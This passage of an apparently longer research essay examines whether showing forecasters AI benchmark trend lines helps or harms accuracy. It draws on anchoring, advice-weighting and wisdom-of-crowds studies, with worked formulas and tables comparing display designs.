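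Short data series support the opposite conclusion. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because the data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases are hard to find. Benchmark scores are easier to quantify, but there are few of them. A daily exchange rate gives a model hundreds of past values, while METR's time-horizon series had only 11 records by January 2026, at irregular intervals. The software used in the HFC could not be used on such data without changes, since a standard ARIMA model expects evenly spaced values.

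According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, people tend to forecast more accurately than quantitative methods when data are sparse. This is a reason to distrust a curve fitted to four or five benchmark scores, though AI may be a partial exception because people's errors in forecasting it have been so one-sided.

AI questions also tend to look further ahead. Questions in the second HFC trial stayed open for 87 days on average, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Errors in an estimated growth rate compound over that time, so a displayed trend extrapolation could mislead people far more than most of the HFC's model forecasts could.

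Forecasting skill may not carry over to AI questions either. The forecasters who benefited in the HFC were good at geopolitical and economic questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than domain experts on the four AI test results, despite excellent records on geopolitical and economic questions. Someone who can judge an oil forecast may still dismiss a good AI trend as hype. A platform couldn't assume that its most accurate members would know when to trust a trend extrapolation, at least until it had scored them on enough AI questions.

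Benjamin and colleagues found that bad data caused most of the poor model forecasts in 2019, and that choosing a good enough model was easier than finding good data. Some sources revised their past figures. Some questions had no suitable series, and the SAGE team used marginal ones to cover as many questions as possible. It later concluded that it should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. This lesson is the most likely to carry over to AI questions, because AI series have similar faults. METR has recalculated its time horizons, for example, and some FrontierMath problems were flawed. A tournament that put an extrapolation on every AI question would also have to use marginal data for some of them.

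## Do forecasters anchor on a displayed forecast or ignore it?

If forecasters ignore a displayed trend line, it has little effect on their accuracy, whether it is good or bad. Anchoring would pull their forecasts too close to the line, but people also tend to keep their own opinions when given advice, as forecasters in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition mostly did.

The best-known demonstration of anchoring, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, uses an irrelevant number. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations (described in Collins 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. A 55-point difference on the wheel moved the answers by 20 points, or about 36% as much.

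Research on advice suggests instead that forecasters may discount a displayed forecast. Abeliuk and colleagues cite studies in which people gave an adviser's opinion less weight than their own, and moved less towards the same advice when researchers labelled it as statistical. People also lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

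How much people already know probably explains part of the difference. Few people in 1974 could have said how many African countries were in the United Nations, so even a number from a wheel could influence them, whereas someone forecasting an exchange rate can look up today's value. Forecasters new to an obscure AI benchmark may know almost as little about it as those people knew about UN membership.

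### Estimating the weight

Abeliuk and colleagues assumed that each person's forecast mixes what they already believed with what the model predicted:

final forecast = a × own prior + (1 − a) × model forecast.

The model weight is 1 − a, so a is 1 for a forecaster who ignores the model and 0 for one who copies it.

Nobody recorded what people believed before they saw the model forecast, so the researchers compared two randomly assigned groups. Both groups saw a history chart, and one also saw the model forecast. The researchers used the chart-only group's forecasts to estimate what the other group would have thought without the model.

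Suppose the chart-only group gives an outcome a 40% chance on average, the model gives it 80%, and people who can see the model give it 45.6%. They have moved 5.6 of the 40 points towards the model, so the model's weight is 14%. The researchers estimated a, the weight on the chart-only forecast, by finding the value that best fitted the forecasts for each question and period, using separate priors for more and less skilled forecasters. The average a was 0.86, which means an average model weight of 14%.

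The spread of the forecasts leads to a similar estimate. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards one number, keeping a weight of a on their own forecast, the variance falls to a² of its original value. Abeliuk and colleagues report a fall from 0.073 to 0.052, which implies an a of 0.84. (Their text swaps the two groups' figures, apparently by mistake.) A few people copying the model couldn't explain a fall this large. If one person in seven had copied it and the rest had ignored it, the variance would have fallen by at most 14%, but it fell by 29%.

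The paper doesn't name the trial that supplied its data, but it was almost certainly the 2018 trial. The participants were unpaid volunteers, whereas those on the same platform in 2019 were paid, and one question asked for the South Korean exchange rate on 29 June 2018.

The date matters because the 2018 groups may not have been equally good at forecasting. The chart group did better than the model group even on questions where both saw the same page. Abeliuk and colleagues' method treats any difference between the groups as the model's influence, so a difference in ability could push the estimate up or down. Using separate priors for two levels of skill only partly fixes this. The 14% is a rough estimate, and it could reflect forecasters' distrust of the model, confidence in their own research, or both.

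### Who used the forecast, and when

When the model forecast did not confirm what people already thought, more skilled forecasters gave it about 15% of the weight and less skilled forecasters gave it about 7%. The weight was about six percentage points higher when the forecast did confirm their view.

A model forecast "confirmed" the group's view if it was more extreme than the group's own forecast in the direction the group already leaned. For example, if the group gave an event a 70% chance, a model forecast of 80% confirmed its view, but one of 60% did not. Confirmation raised the weight by 7.6 points among less skilled forecasters and 4.4 points among more skilled ones.

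The skilled half of forecasters relied modestly more on the model when its forecasts were useful. When the share of the chart-only group that the model beat rose by one standard deviation, skilled forecasters gave the model 4.6 points more weight. The rest gave it 1.5 points more, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

Together, these factors explained less than a fifth of the variation in the weights. Cause and effect are also unclear, as the researchers acknowledge. Recognising a good model forecast may make someone more accurate, or people who put more effort into the tournament may do better at both.

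The confirmation result suggests that a trend line may do little to correct people's scepticism about AI. Suppose forecasters think a benchmark score has a 30% chance of passing 80. An extrapolation that puts the chance at 10% confirms their view, and one that puts it at 60% contradicts them. If they behaved like the 2018 volunteers, they would give more weight to the 10% extrapolation, which would make them more sceptical.

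More encouragingly, the regressions show that people gave more weight to model forecasts that were further from their own, by about four to six points for each standard deviation of distance. But the paper's introduction describes the opposite pattern, and the weight is hard to measure when the two forecasts are close. If both forecasts are 40%, any weight on the model's forecast predicts a final answer of 40%.

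### What a 14% weight would do to an AI forecast

Suppose forecasters expect a benchmark score 20 points below the eventual result, and the trend line is 5 points above it. With a model weight of 14%, their error becomes

0.86 × (−20) + 0.14 × 5 = −16.5.

Forecasters would still be 16.5 points too low, even though the trend line was far more accurate than their own forecasts. They would have to give the line 80% of the weight to eliminate the error. But giving the line less weight also limits their error when the line is wrong, as the right-hand column of this table shows.

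| Model weight | People 20 points too low, line 5 too high | People exactly right, line 20 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 18.3 too low | 1.4 too low |
| 14% | 16.5 too low | 2.8 too low |
| 50% | 7.5 too low | 10 too low |
| 80% | exactly right | 16 too low |

The weight could be higher on AI questions. The 14% measures only what the model forecast added for people who could already see a history chart, and an ARIMA forecast often adds little to such a chart. A platform that now shows only text would be adding both the history and the extrapolation.

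Many forecasters can also now ask a language model for help, which hardly anyone could in 2018. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several language models copied the prediction-market forecasts in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A forecaster who pasted a question page into such a model might get the displayed trend extrapolation back as if it were a second opinion.

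The weight could also be lower on AI questions. People in the 2018 trial relied less on the model when its past forecasts had been poor and when questions were difficult. The questions lasted 53 days on average, so volunteers could see within months how well the model was doing. On AI questions that stay open for a year, forecasters would wait much longer for evidence that the trend lines were reliable. Abeliuk and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to settings where models perform better or worse relative to people than they did in the trial.

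### Reliable forecasts and poor advice

Experiments on business forecasting suggest that people often misjudge when to rely on a statistical forecast. In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) gave people series with regular patterns that events such as sales promotions occasionally disrupted. The statistical forecast captured the regular pattern, and people had to judge the effect of the events. The researchers varied how complex and noisy the series were, how useful and noticeable the event information was, and whether and how they displayed the statistical forecast.

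Seeing the forecast helped under some conditions, but people used it badly. They changed it when it was highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment. People forecasting AI questions could make the same mistakes with a trend line. They might alter a well-supported extrapolation on a hunch, or discard it when they hear of a coming model release instead of adding the release's likely effect to the trend.

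*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, planners' changes to the statistical forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, but here too, small ones often reduced accuracy. One plausible explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew something important and small ones out of habit.

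Another experiment, with promotions, is less encouraging for AI questions. *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* found that people's forecasts were too low during promotions and too high at other times, whether or not they saw statistical forecasts. Seeing those forecasts improved accuracy only by reducing random scatter in people's answers. A tournament's median already cancels much of that scatter, so a display that only reduced scatter would not correct the shared underestimates on AI benchmarks.

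More recently, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of deliberately poor advice in an experiment that randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. One used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third, given to the control group, used an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

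The 991 people in the analysis each answered six forecasting questions in November 2023, and the outcomes became known around the end of December. The questions covered a stock index, migrant arrivals in Europe by sea, the computing power of the Bitcoin network, commercial flights, the number of new AI papers, and the dollar–rouble exchange rate. Participants had to use their chatbot at least once but could otherwise ignore it.

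The good GPT-4 Turbo assistant reduced the average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the poor one reduced it by 28%, with no significant difference between them. The Bitcoin question distorted this comparison because many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. In an unplanned analysis without that question, Schoenegger and colleagues found a 41% reduction with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one.

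People didn't just copy the poor assistant. When the researchers asked it directly how many AI papers would appear in December, its answer was more than four times the true number, but people who used it had smaller errors on that question than the control group (0.47 against 0.68 in standardised units). Some blind copying could be hidden, because participants may have received different answers in their own conversations and the researchers limited the influence of extreme errors. But a rough figure and a discussion of how to estimate may help someone who has no idea whether the answer is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

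Without the Bitcoin question, the average error of the group medians was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. People using the poor assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median was less accurate. With all six questions included, their median was the most accurate of the three groups, so the poor assistant's harm to the median appears only when one question is dropped after seeing the data.

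The two assistants were also much more capable than the control group's chatbot, so the numbers themselves may have contributed little to the improvement. Unlike the model forecasts in the HFC, the assistants helped forecasters about equally regardless of skill, though Schoenegger and colleagues measured skill with only a short test.

### When is it a mistake to follow the number?

Staying close to a displayed number is a mistake only if people give it more weight than it deserves. Collins makes this argument about experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which workers used an AI model to help predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this claim, but in one experiment its real accuracy was about 60%. Workers often followed its wrong answers, which the researchers called anchoring bias.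 Collins replies that it is reasonable to trust a model after seeing evidence that it is 85% accurate.

The same data show that anchoring is hard to remove without losing useful advice. Every change to the task that made workers less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers also made them less likely to follow its right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

In simple cases we can calculate how much weight a model deserves. If people and the model are both unbiased, and their errors are unrelated, the best model weight is

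(people's typical error)² / [(people's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²].

If the model and the forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight for the model is 50%. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight falls to 20% when the model's typical error is twice the forecasters', and to 14% when it is about 2.5 times theirs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 14% is best when the model's typical error is about 1.5 times theirs.

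By this standard, the volunteers may have been about right in 2018, when the model was less accurate than they were. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated different levels of trust and found that trusting the model more helped when it was good and hurt when it was poor, and that the losses were somewhat larger than the gains. They concluded that people should mostly keep their own views unless they have strong reason to expect the model to do better.

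Collins thinks people usually rely on algorithms too little, because algorithms beat people at most statistical prediction tasks. Data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues partly support this. Among people who chose to use a model's forecasts, those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points were about as accurate as the model, while those who could change ten forecasts by any amount made those forecasts worse. But that model was better than the people using it. A platform would have to show, question by question, that AI trend lines are also better than its forecasters before it could call giving the trend lines little weight a mistake.

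### Displayed numbers in AI surveys

AI Digest's revenue question shows how people can use an outdated number sensibly and still be misled. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. Applying the same growth to the better figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. On that assumption, the outdated baseline would account for about $6 billion of the forecast's $14.4 billion shortfall, or 40%, and underestimated growth would account for the rest.

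Some respondents may have misread the question, which asked for the annualised rate at the end of the year rather than total revenue for 2025. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full-year total, and 22 were unclear, so misreading was probably a minor cause.

On public concern about AI, the same respondents moved too far from the displayed figure, so a general tendency to anchor can't easily explain both errors. They seem to have started from the displayed figure each time and misjudged how fast it would grow.

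LEAP's question about time horizons fits this explanation too. Panellists in April 2026 saw a baseline of 1.5 hours. Growth from there at METR's rate since 2019 would have given 3.7 hours by the end of the year, and growth at the rate since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. The experts' median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute survey was 3.4 hours, slightly below even the slower trend. They might have gone higher if the page had also shown a growth rate, but nobody tested this.

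A different LEAP question led to a public dispute about anchoring. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for actual progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and unload a dishwasher.

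In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey had no option for less progress than its slow scenario. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose a scenario with large advances, and the three descriptions might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute added that a strong effect should have produced answers that conflicted with the rest of the survey, and saw no sign of this.

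Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from one version of it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. In another survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. These results show that wording can matter enormously, but Bouchard is right that only comparing two versions could show whether it did in LEAP.

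The critics did establish that the institute had misreported the answers. It had described 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, when it was the average prediction of how many panellists would choose that scenario. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these can differ. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best prediction of the panel's vote is

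0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute corrected the wording. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. A trend display could cause similar confusion. Forecasters might mistake a 50% time horizon for an 80% one, for example, and their errors would then look like anchoring or distrust.

LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had published a straight-line extrapolation of the best language models' ForecastBench scores. It reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The best model at the time had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and the best scores were improving by about 0.016 a year.

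The panel's answers, published in February 2026, predicted later dates. Good Judgment gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* dates likely parity to July 2026, so the trend line's date was close, and if anything slightly late. However, the superforecasters' scores came from a single round in 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters in that round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers.

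There is no evidence that the survey showed the panellists the trend extrapolation, so we can't conclude that they ignored a good forecast. Some of them had probably seen it, because the institute had published it four months before the results, but Good Judgment's account of the question and the panellists' reasons doesn't mention it. The extrapolation also estimated when AI would match superforecasters, while the panel was asked about beating them. One superforecaster argued that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard", and Bastani and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own trend line. A panellist who started from November 2026 and added a year or two for this reason would have answered 2028, the same as someone who had never seen the line.

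## Does one displayed trend make the crowd's forecast worse?

Pooling forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Showing everyone the same trend line could therefore make the crowd's forecast worse, even if it improved most individual forecasts.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use an identity that shows how much a crowd gains from disagreement:

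(crowd's error)² = average of individuals' squared errors − variance of their forecasts.

Here the crowd's forecast is the mean, and the variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from that mean. Suppose three people forecast 40, 55 and 70 for a benchmark score that turns out to be 60. Their squared errors are 400, 25 and 100, which average 175. The mean forecast is 55, so the variance is (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 25, the square of the crowd's five-point error. The identity isn't exact for the median, which many tournaments use, but the median can't remove a shared error either.

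Reducing the variance doesn't necessarily harm the crowd's forecast, because individual errors usually change at the same time. If the three people each move halfway towards 55, their forecasts become 47.5, 55 and 62.5. The variance falls to 37.5, the average squared error falls to 62.5, and the crowd's forecast is still five points too low.

### What a shared line does to a large crowd

In the first HFC trial, whose questions were about geopolitics and economics, forecasts varied less among people who saw a model forecast as well as a chart. Their average variance was 0.052, compared with 0.073 among those who saw only a chart. Abeliuk and colleagues give these figures with the group labels swapped, almost certainly by mistake. They describe the change as a decrease, but their labels imply a 40% increase. They also report an average weight of 0.86 on people's own views, which would give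 a variance of 0.86² × 0.073 = 0.054 for those who saw the model forecast, close to 0.052.

To see what this does to accuracy, split each person's error into a part that everyone shares, h, and a private part that averages zero across people. Let m be the model's error and w the model weight. Once everyone has seen the model forecast, the shared error is

(1 − w)h + wm.

The display also multiplies the private errors by 1 − w, but in a large crowd they cancel almost completely anyway. The display therefore improves the crowd's forecast if the new shared error is smaller in size than h and worsens it if the error is larger. Variance can fall in either case.

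Two questions from AI Digest's 2025 survey can illustrate both cases, with hypothetical trend lines added. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Suppose the page had shown a trend line ending at 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, because progress slowed as scores neared the ceiling. Suppose the page had shown a line that continued the rapid gains of late 2024 to 100%.

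| Model weight | Cybench, line exactly right | SWE-bench Verified, line at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points too low | 7.1 too high |
| 14% | 17.2 too low | 8.8 too high |
| 50% | 10 too low | 13.1 too high |

At the 14% weight estimated from the 2018 trial, the good trend line removes 2.8 points of error and the bad one adds 1.7. Displaying the lines therefore reduces total error across the two questions, mostly because the crowd's miss on Cybench was so large.

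When a crowd's forecast is far off in one direction, a trend line that errs in the other direction makes the forecast worse only if the line's error is much larger than the crowd's. If the crowd is 20 points too low and gives the line 14% of the weight, the line has to be more than 266 points too high to do harm, which is impossible on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%. With a weight of 50%, it has to be more than 60 points too high. But a line that errs in the same direction as the crowd, and by more, always makes the forecast worse, as in the SWE-bench example.

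Many AI questions have small crowds, where private errors matter. The Metaculus question on Humanity's Last Exam listed fourteen forecasters. If their private errors were typically 20 points and unrelated, their average would be off by about 5.3 points from these errors alone. Giving the trend line a 14% weight would cut that to 4.6, so even a line with the same shared error as the crowd would help slightly.

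### Crowds that saw each other's estimates

To test what happens when people see a common number, Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

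Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. On average, a range built outwards from the middle estimates had to include about one more estimate on each side before it contained the truth.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individuals had become more accurate. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and pointed out that this follows from the identity. If the crowd's error stays the same while the variance falls, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. The deliberately poor chatbot tested by Schoenegger and colleagues may have had a similar effect, improving individual forecasts but not the medians when the Bitcoin question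 is excluded.

These results don't apply directly to a trend line, because the Zurich students saw only a summary of what the group already believed. Abeliuk and colleagues note that a machine forecast is independent of the crowd, so it can shift the average forecast as well as narrow the spread.

In the Zurich experiment, a bad number accidentally helped. Most estimates were too low, but a few were enormous. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, while the median of all first estimates was 130 and the arithmetic mean was 2,644. Students who saw their group's mean therefore usually saw a number well above most of the estimates, and their own estimates drifted upwards, towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the crowd's error fell slightly in that condition. The formula gives the same result when the crowd is too low and the displayed number is too high.

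A default trend line resembles a group member whom everybody listens to, and some evidence suggests that such members make group estimates less accurate. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarises an online experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones.

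However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few estimates were extremely high, because it stopped them from dominating the average. It tended to hurt when the distribution was closer to a bell curve. Tournaments that use the median would benefit less from concentrated influence, since a median already limits the effect of extreme answers. Also, the influential person in the paper's model is a random member of the group and shares its biases, whereas a trend line may not.

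### Copying a displayed price

ForecastBench offers evidence on how forecasters use a number that is usually accurate. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these questions, forecasters see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the superforecasters who took part in 2024 saw it too.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. ForecastBench scores these questions on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50. Copying the price would earn 70.9. Seeing the price raised the median score of the benchmark's own AI models from 51.5 to 68.1, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a copier would. The superforecasters scored 75.6, so they seem to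 have improved on the price.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, but this test is harsher because it compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price they had been shown.

Some AI systems may be copying the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with it. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove copying, because half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would be close to them. Good Judgment complains that nobody has investigated whether the top systems forecast independently. GPT-4.5, which followed the prices almost exactly, was the best-scoring model in the October 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues.

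Copying a good market price is a reasonable strategy for a single forecaster, but it adds no information to the crowd's forecast. Ten copies have the same error as one, and they can outweigh the forecasts of people who know something different. Five independent forecasts of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 have a median of 60. If one more person copies a trend line at 90, the median rises to 65, and if four more people copy it, the median rises to 80. A market price at least combines the views of many traders, but a trend extrapolation comes from one model, and a crowd that copied it would be no better than that model.

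### Harms that the formula leaves out

The shared-error formula assumes that seeing the line doesn't reduce how much research people do. Benjamin and colleagues warn that forecasters who trust a model too much may not feel motivated to add what they know, which on an AI question could be news of a delayed release or of faulty problems in a benchmark. A small drop in research would be enough to cancel the line's benefit. In the Cybench example, a perfect line with a 14% weight reduces the crowd's error from 20 points to 17.2. If people did less research because of the line, and their shared error grew from 20 points to 24, the final error would be 20.6.

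There is little evidence on whether seeing a trend makes forecasters do less research. In the second HFC trial, people who saw charts and model forecasts made an average of 131.5 forecasts each, compared with 132.4 for people who saw only charts, but they may still have read less. Abeliuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice affected people's research less than their final judgements, which is mildly reassuring.

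A default display could also repeat one mistake across many questions. Suppose a platform fits trend lines to 20 benchmarks, and each line's forecast is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the average of the 20 forecasts is off by about 2 points. If progress slows on every benchmark and the lines all miss the slowdown, the average is off by 10 points. Anyone using the tournament to judge AI progress as a whole would then be relying on 20 forecasts that were all too high for the same reason.

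Forecasters could ask a language model for a second opinion, but that opinion might not be very independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured errors against yes-or-no outcomes, and on that measure two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. But Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make such similar predictions that adding another one often helps little.

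Spiro then checked whether the Metaculus crowd moved towards the language models' forecasts after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear effect beyond a general movement towards the truth. This is weak evidence that crowds resist a shared source, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the question pages did not display the models' forecasts.

A displayed trend can also mislead people who read the forecasts, because they may take agreement as a sign of certainty when it only reflects a common source. The fall in variance in 2018 made the typical spread of forecasts about 16% narrower. In the three-person example, the original forecasts run from 40 to 70, a range that includes the true score of 60. If everyone moves three-quarters of the way towards 55, the range becomes 51 to 59. The crowd is exactly as wrong as before, but a reader would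 now have good reason to think 60 unlikely. Rauhut warns of this danger for anyone who consults a team of experts without knowing how much they have influenced one another.

### Adding the model when forecasts are combined

A platform could hide the trend line from forecasters and mix it into the crowd's forecast afterwards. If the trend has the same weight either way, the shared-error formula gives the same result as when the trend is displayed. But with the trend hidden, forecasters would still do their own research, the spread of their forecasts would reflect their own disagreement, and the platform could reduce the trend's weight later if the trend broke.

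In the second HFC trial, adding model forecasts at this stage improved the Brier score by 2–3%, compared with 6% for showing them to forecasters. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, so the trial doesn't establish that displaying a model works better. Some people in the crowd had already seen the model forecasts, which probably reduced the gain from adding them later.

Adding the model helped more when few people had answered. When Benjamin and colleagues removed random groups of forecasters, the combined forecast lost much less accuracy if it included the model. This could be useful for questions about obscure AI benchmarks, if the extrapolation is reasonably accurate.

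The best-performing method in that trial counted the model as eight average forecasters on questions with a time series. If all forecasters had equal weight, the model would make up half of the combined forecast when eight people answered and 10% when 72 did.

If the platform also shows the model to forecasters, it counts the model twice. When people give a displayed model a weight of w, and the platform then gives it a weight of v, the model's total share is

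v + (1 − v)w.

If 72 forecasters have each already given the model 14% weight, counting it as eight more forecasters raises its total weight from 14% to 23%. With fourteen forecasters, the total rises to 45%. A platform that wanted the model to have 25% of the total weight should add it with a weight of only about 13%, but it can't calculate this without knowing w, and finding w requires a comparison group that hasn't seen the model. Double counting was probably milder in the HFC than these figures suggest, because only about a third of the 1,085 people in the combined crowd had access to model forecasts.

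Even without double counting, it is hard to know how much weight to give a model on a particular question. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features that would predict when their models would beat people and found no clear ones. Late in the trial, they trained software to predict whether a model would beat the human aggregate. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.69 at identifying model forecasts that were worse than giving every answer the same probability.

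*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) found that two language models became 17–28% more accurate when they were shown the median human forecast, but that simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. People might respond differently to a displayed forecast, and the comparison covered only 31 questions.

Combining forecasts doesn't always help either. In a tournament on new business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the best language model's predictions were more accurate alone than when combined with the best human's. Averaging works best when the forecasts have different errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of research on forecasting with language models, cites evidence that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that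 duplicates what the group already has. A trend extrapolation might help in this way on AI benchmarks, where the crowd's forecasts have tended to be too low.

A disadvantage of giving a hidden extrapolation a fixed weight, rather than displaying it, is that forecasters can't disregard it when the trend becomes unreliable. If a benchmark's owner announces that a third of the problems are faulty, the extrapolation keeps its full weight until someone at the platform changes it.

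## Which ways of showing a trend are best supported, and how could a platform test them?

The two most promising displays are a chart of past data and a trend extrapolation that appears only after each person has entered a first forecast. A history chart takes little work to add and, because it shows no extrapolation, can't lead all the forecasters toward the same wrong one. Delaying the trend lets the platform record what people thought without it. However, no experiment has compared these designs on AI questions. The evidence comes from the HFC's geopolitical and economic questions, and from experiments in which people estimated calories, judged tissue samples or read charts of disease deaths.

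| Design | Expected gain | Main risk | Evidence | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | None, but forecasts stay independent | People use old figures or overlook the trend | Crowds have often been too low on AI benchmarks | Almost none |
| History chart | Small | Wrong data; people still misjudge growth | Mixed results in the two HFC trials | Checking and updating data |
| One fitted line | Moderate if the crowd is far off and the line is good | Everyone shares the line's error and feels too certain | Small, uncertain gains in the HFC; overly narrow ranges in chart experiments | Data, plus choosing and refitting a curve |
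| Several curves, one of which levels off | Similar, with better ranges | People pick one curve and ignore the rest | Good results with disease forecasts | Data, several curves and an estimate of the ceiling |
| Trend after a first forecast | Similar, plus a record of independent views | People stick to their first answer | Experiments on advice | The same, plus forecasters' time |
| Trend on request | Small | Those who need it don't open it | HFC forecasters rarely used optional tools | The same upkeep for fewer readers |

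### Charts, single lines and several curves

If a platform shows no data, forecasters have to look up the latest figures themselves, and some will find old ones. A history chart gives everyone the same starting point, which helps if the data are right. Most of the work of maintaining the chart is checking the data, and every display with a trend needs the same checks. Benjamin and colleagues could usually spot errors in a series only by rebuilding it by hand from its source.

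Showing people a single line seems to harm their estimates of uncertainty more than their central forecasts. In *Striking a Balance* (2024), people looked at charts of real COVID-19 forecasts, without knowing which disease it was, and predicted American deaths four weeks ahead. Some saw every research group's forecast, between 24 and 44 lines on a chart, and others saw only the average line. The two groups' central predictions were about equally accurate. But people who saw only the average gave ranges that were 43% narrower, and the odds that those ranges contained the outcome were more than 80% lower. Such narrow ranges would hurt forecasters' scores in a tournament that scores whole probability distributions.

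Adding a shaded interval only partly solves the problem. With a 95% interval, the odds that people's ranges contained the outcome were still about 45% lower than with all the lines. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) found that 95% intervals were among the displays people trusted most, yet were the most likely to mislead people about whether deaths would rise or fall. In the same study, separate groups saw the same interval with different captions, and people still trusted it when the caption called it a 50% or 25% interval. A caption warning that the band leaves out some uncertainty might therefore have little effect, and a platform would do better to draw a wider band.

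The most accurate predictions in *Striking a Balance* came from people who saw eight forecast lines. The researchers grouped the forecasts by where they ended and showed one from each group, which kept the outliers. Errors were 16% smaller than when people saw all the lines. That comparison is weak because the people who saw eight lines joined seven weeks later and were younger, but a second experiment found an 11% reduction that was just statistically significant. The choice of charts may also have favored the eight-line display. The researchers classed the forecasts and the outcome as aligned in only one of the five charts, and showing extreme forecasts helps when outcomes are often surprising.

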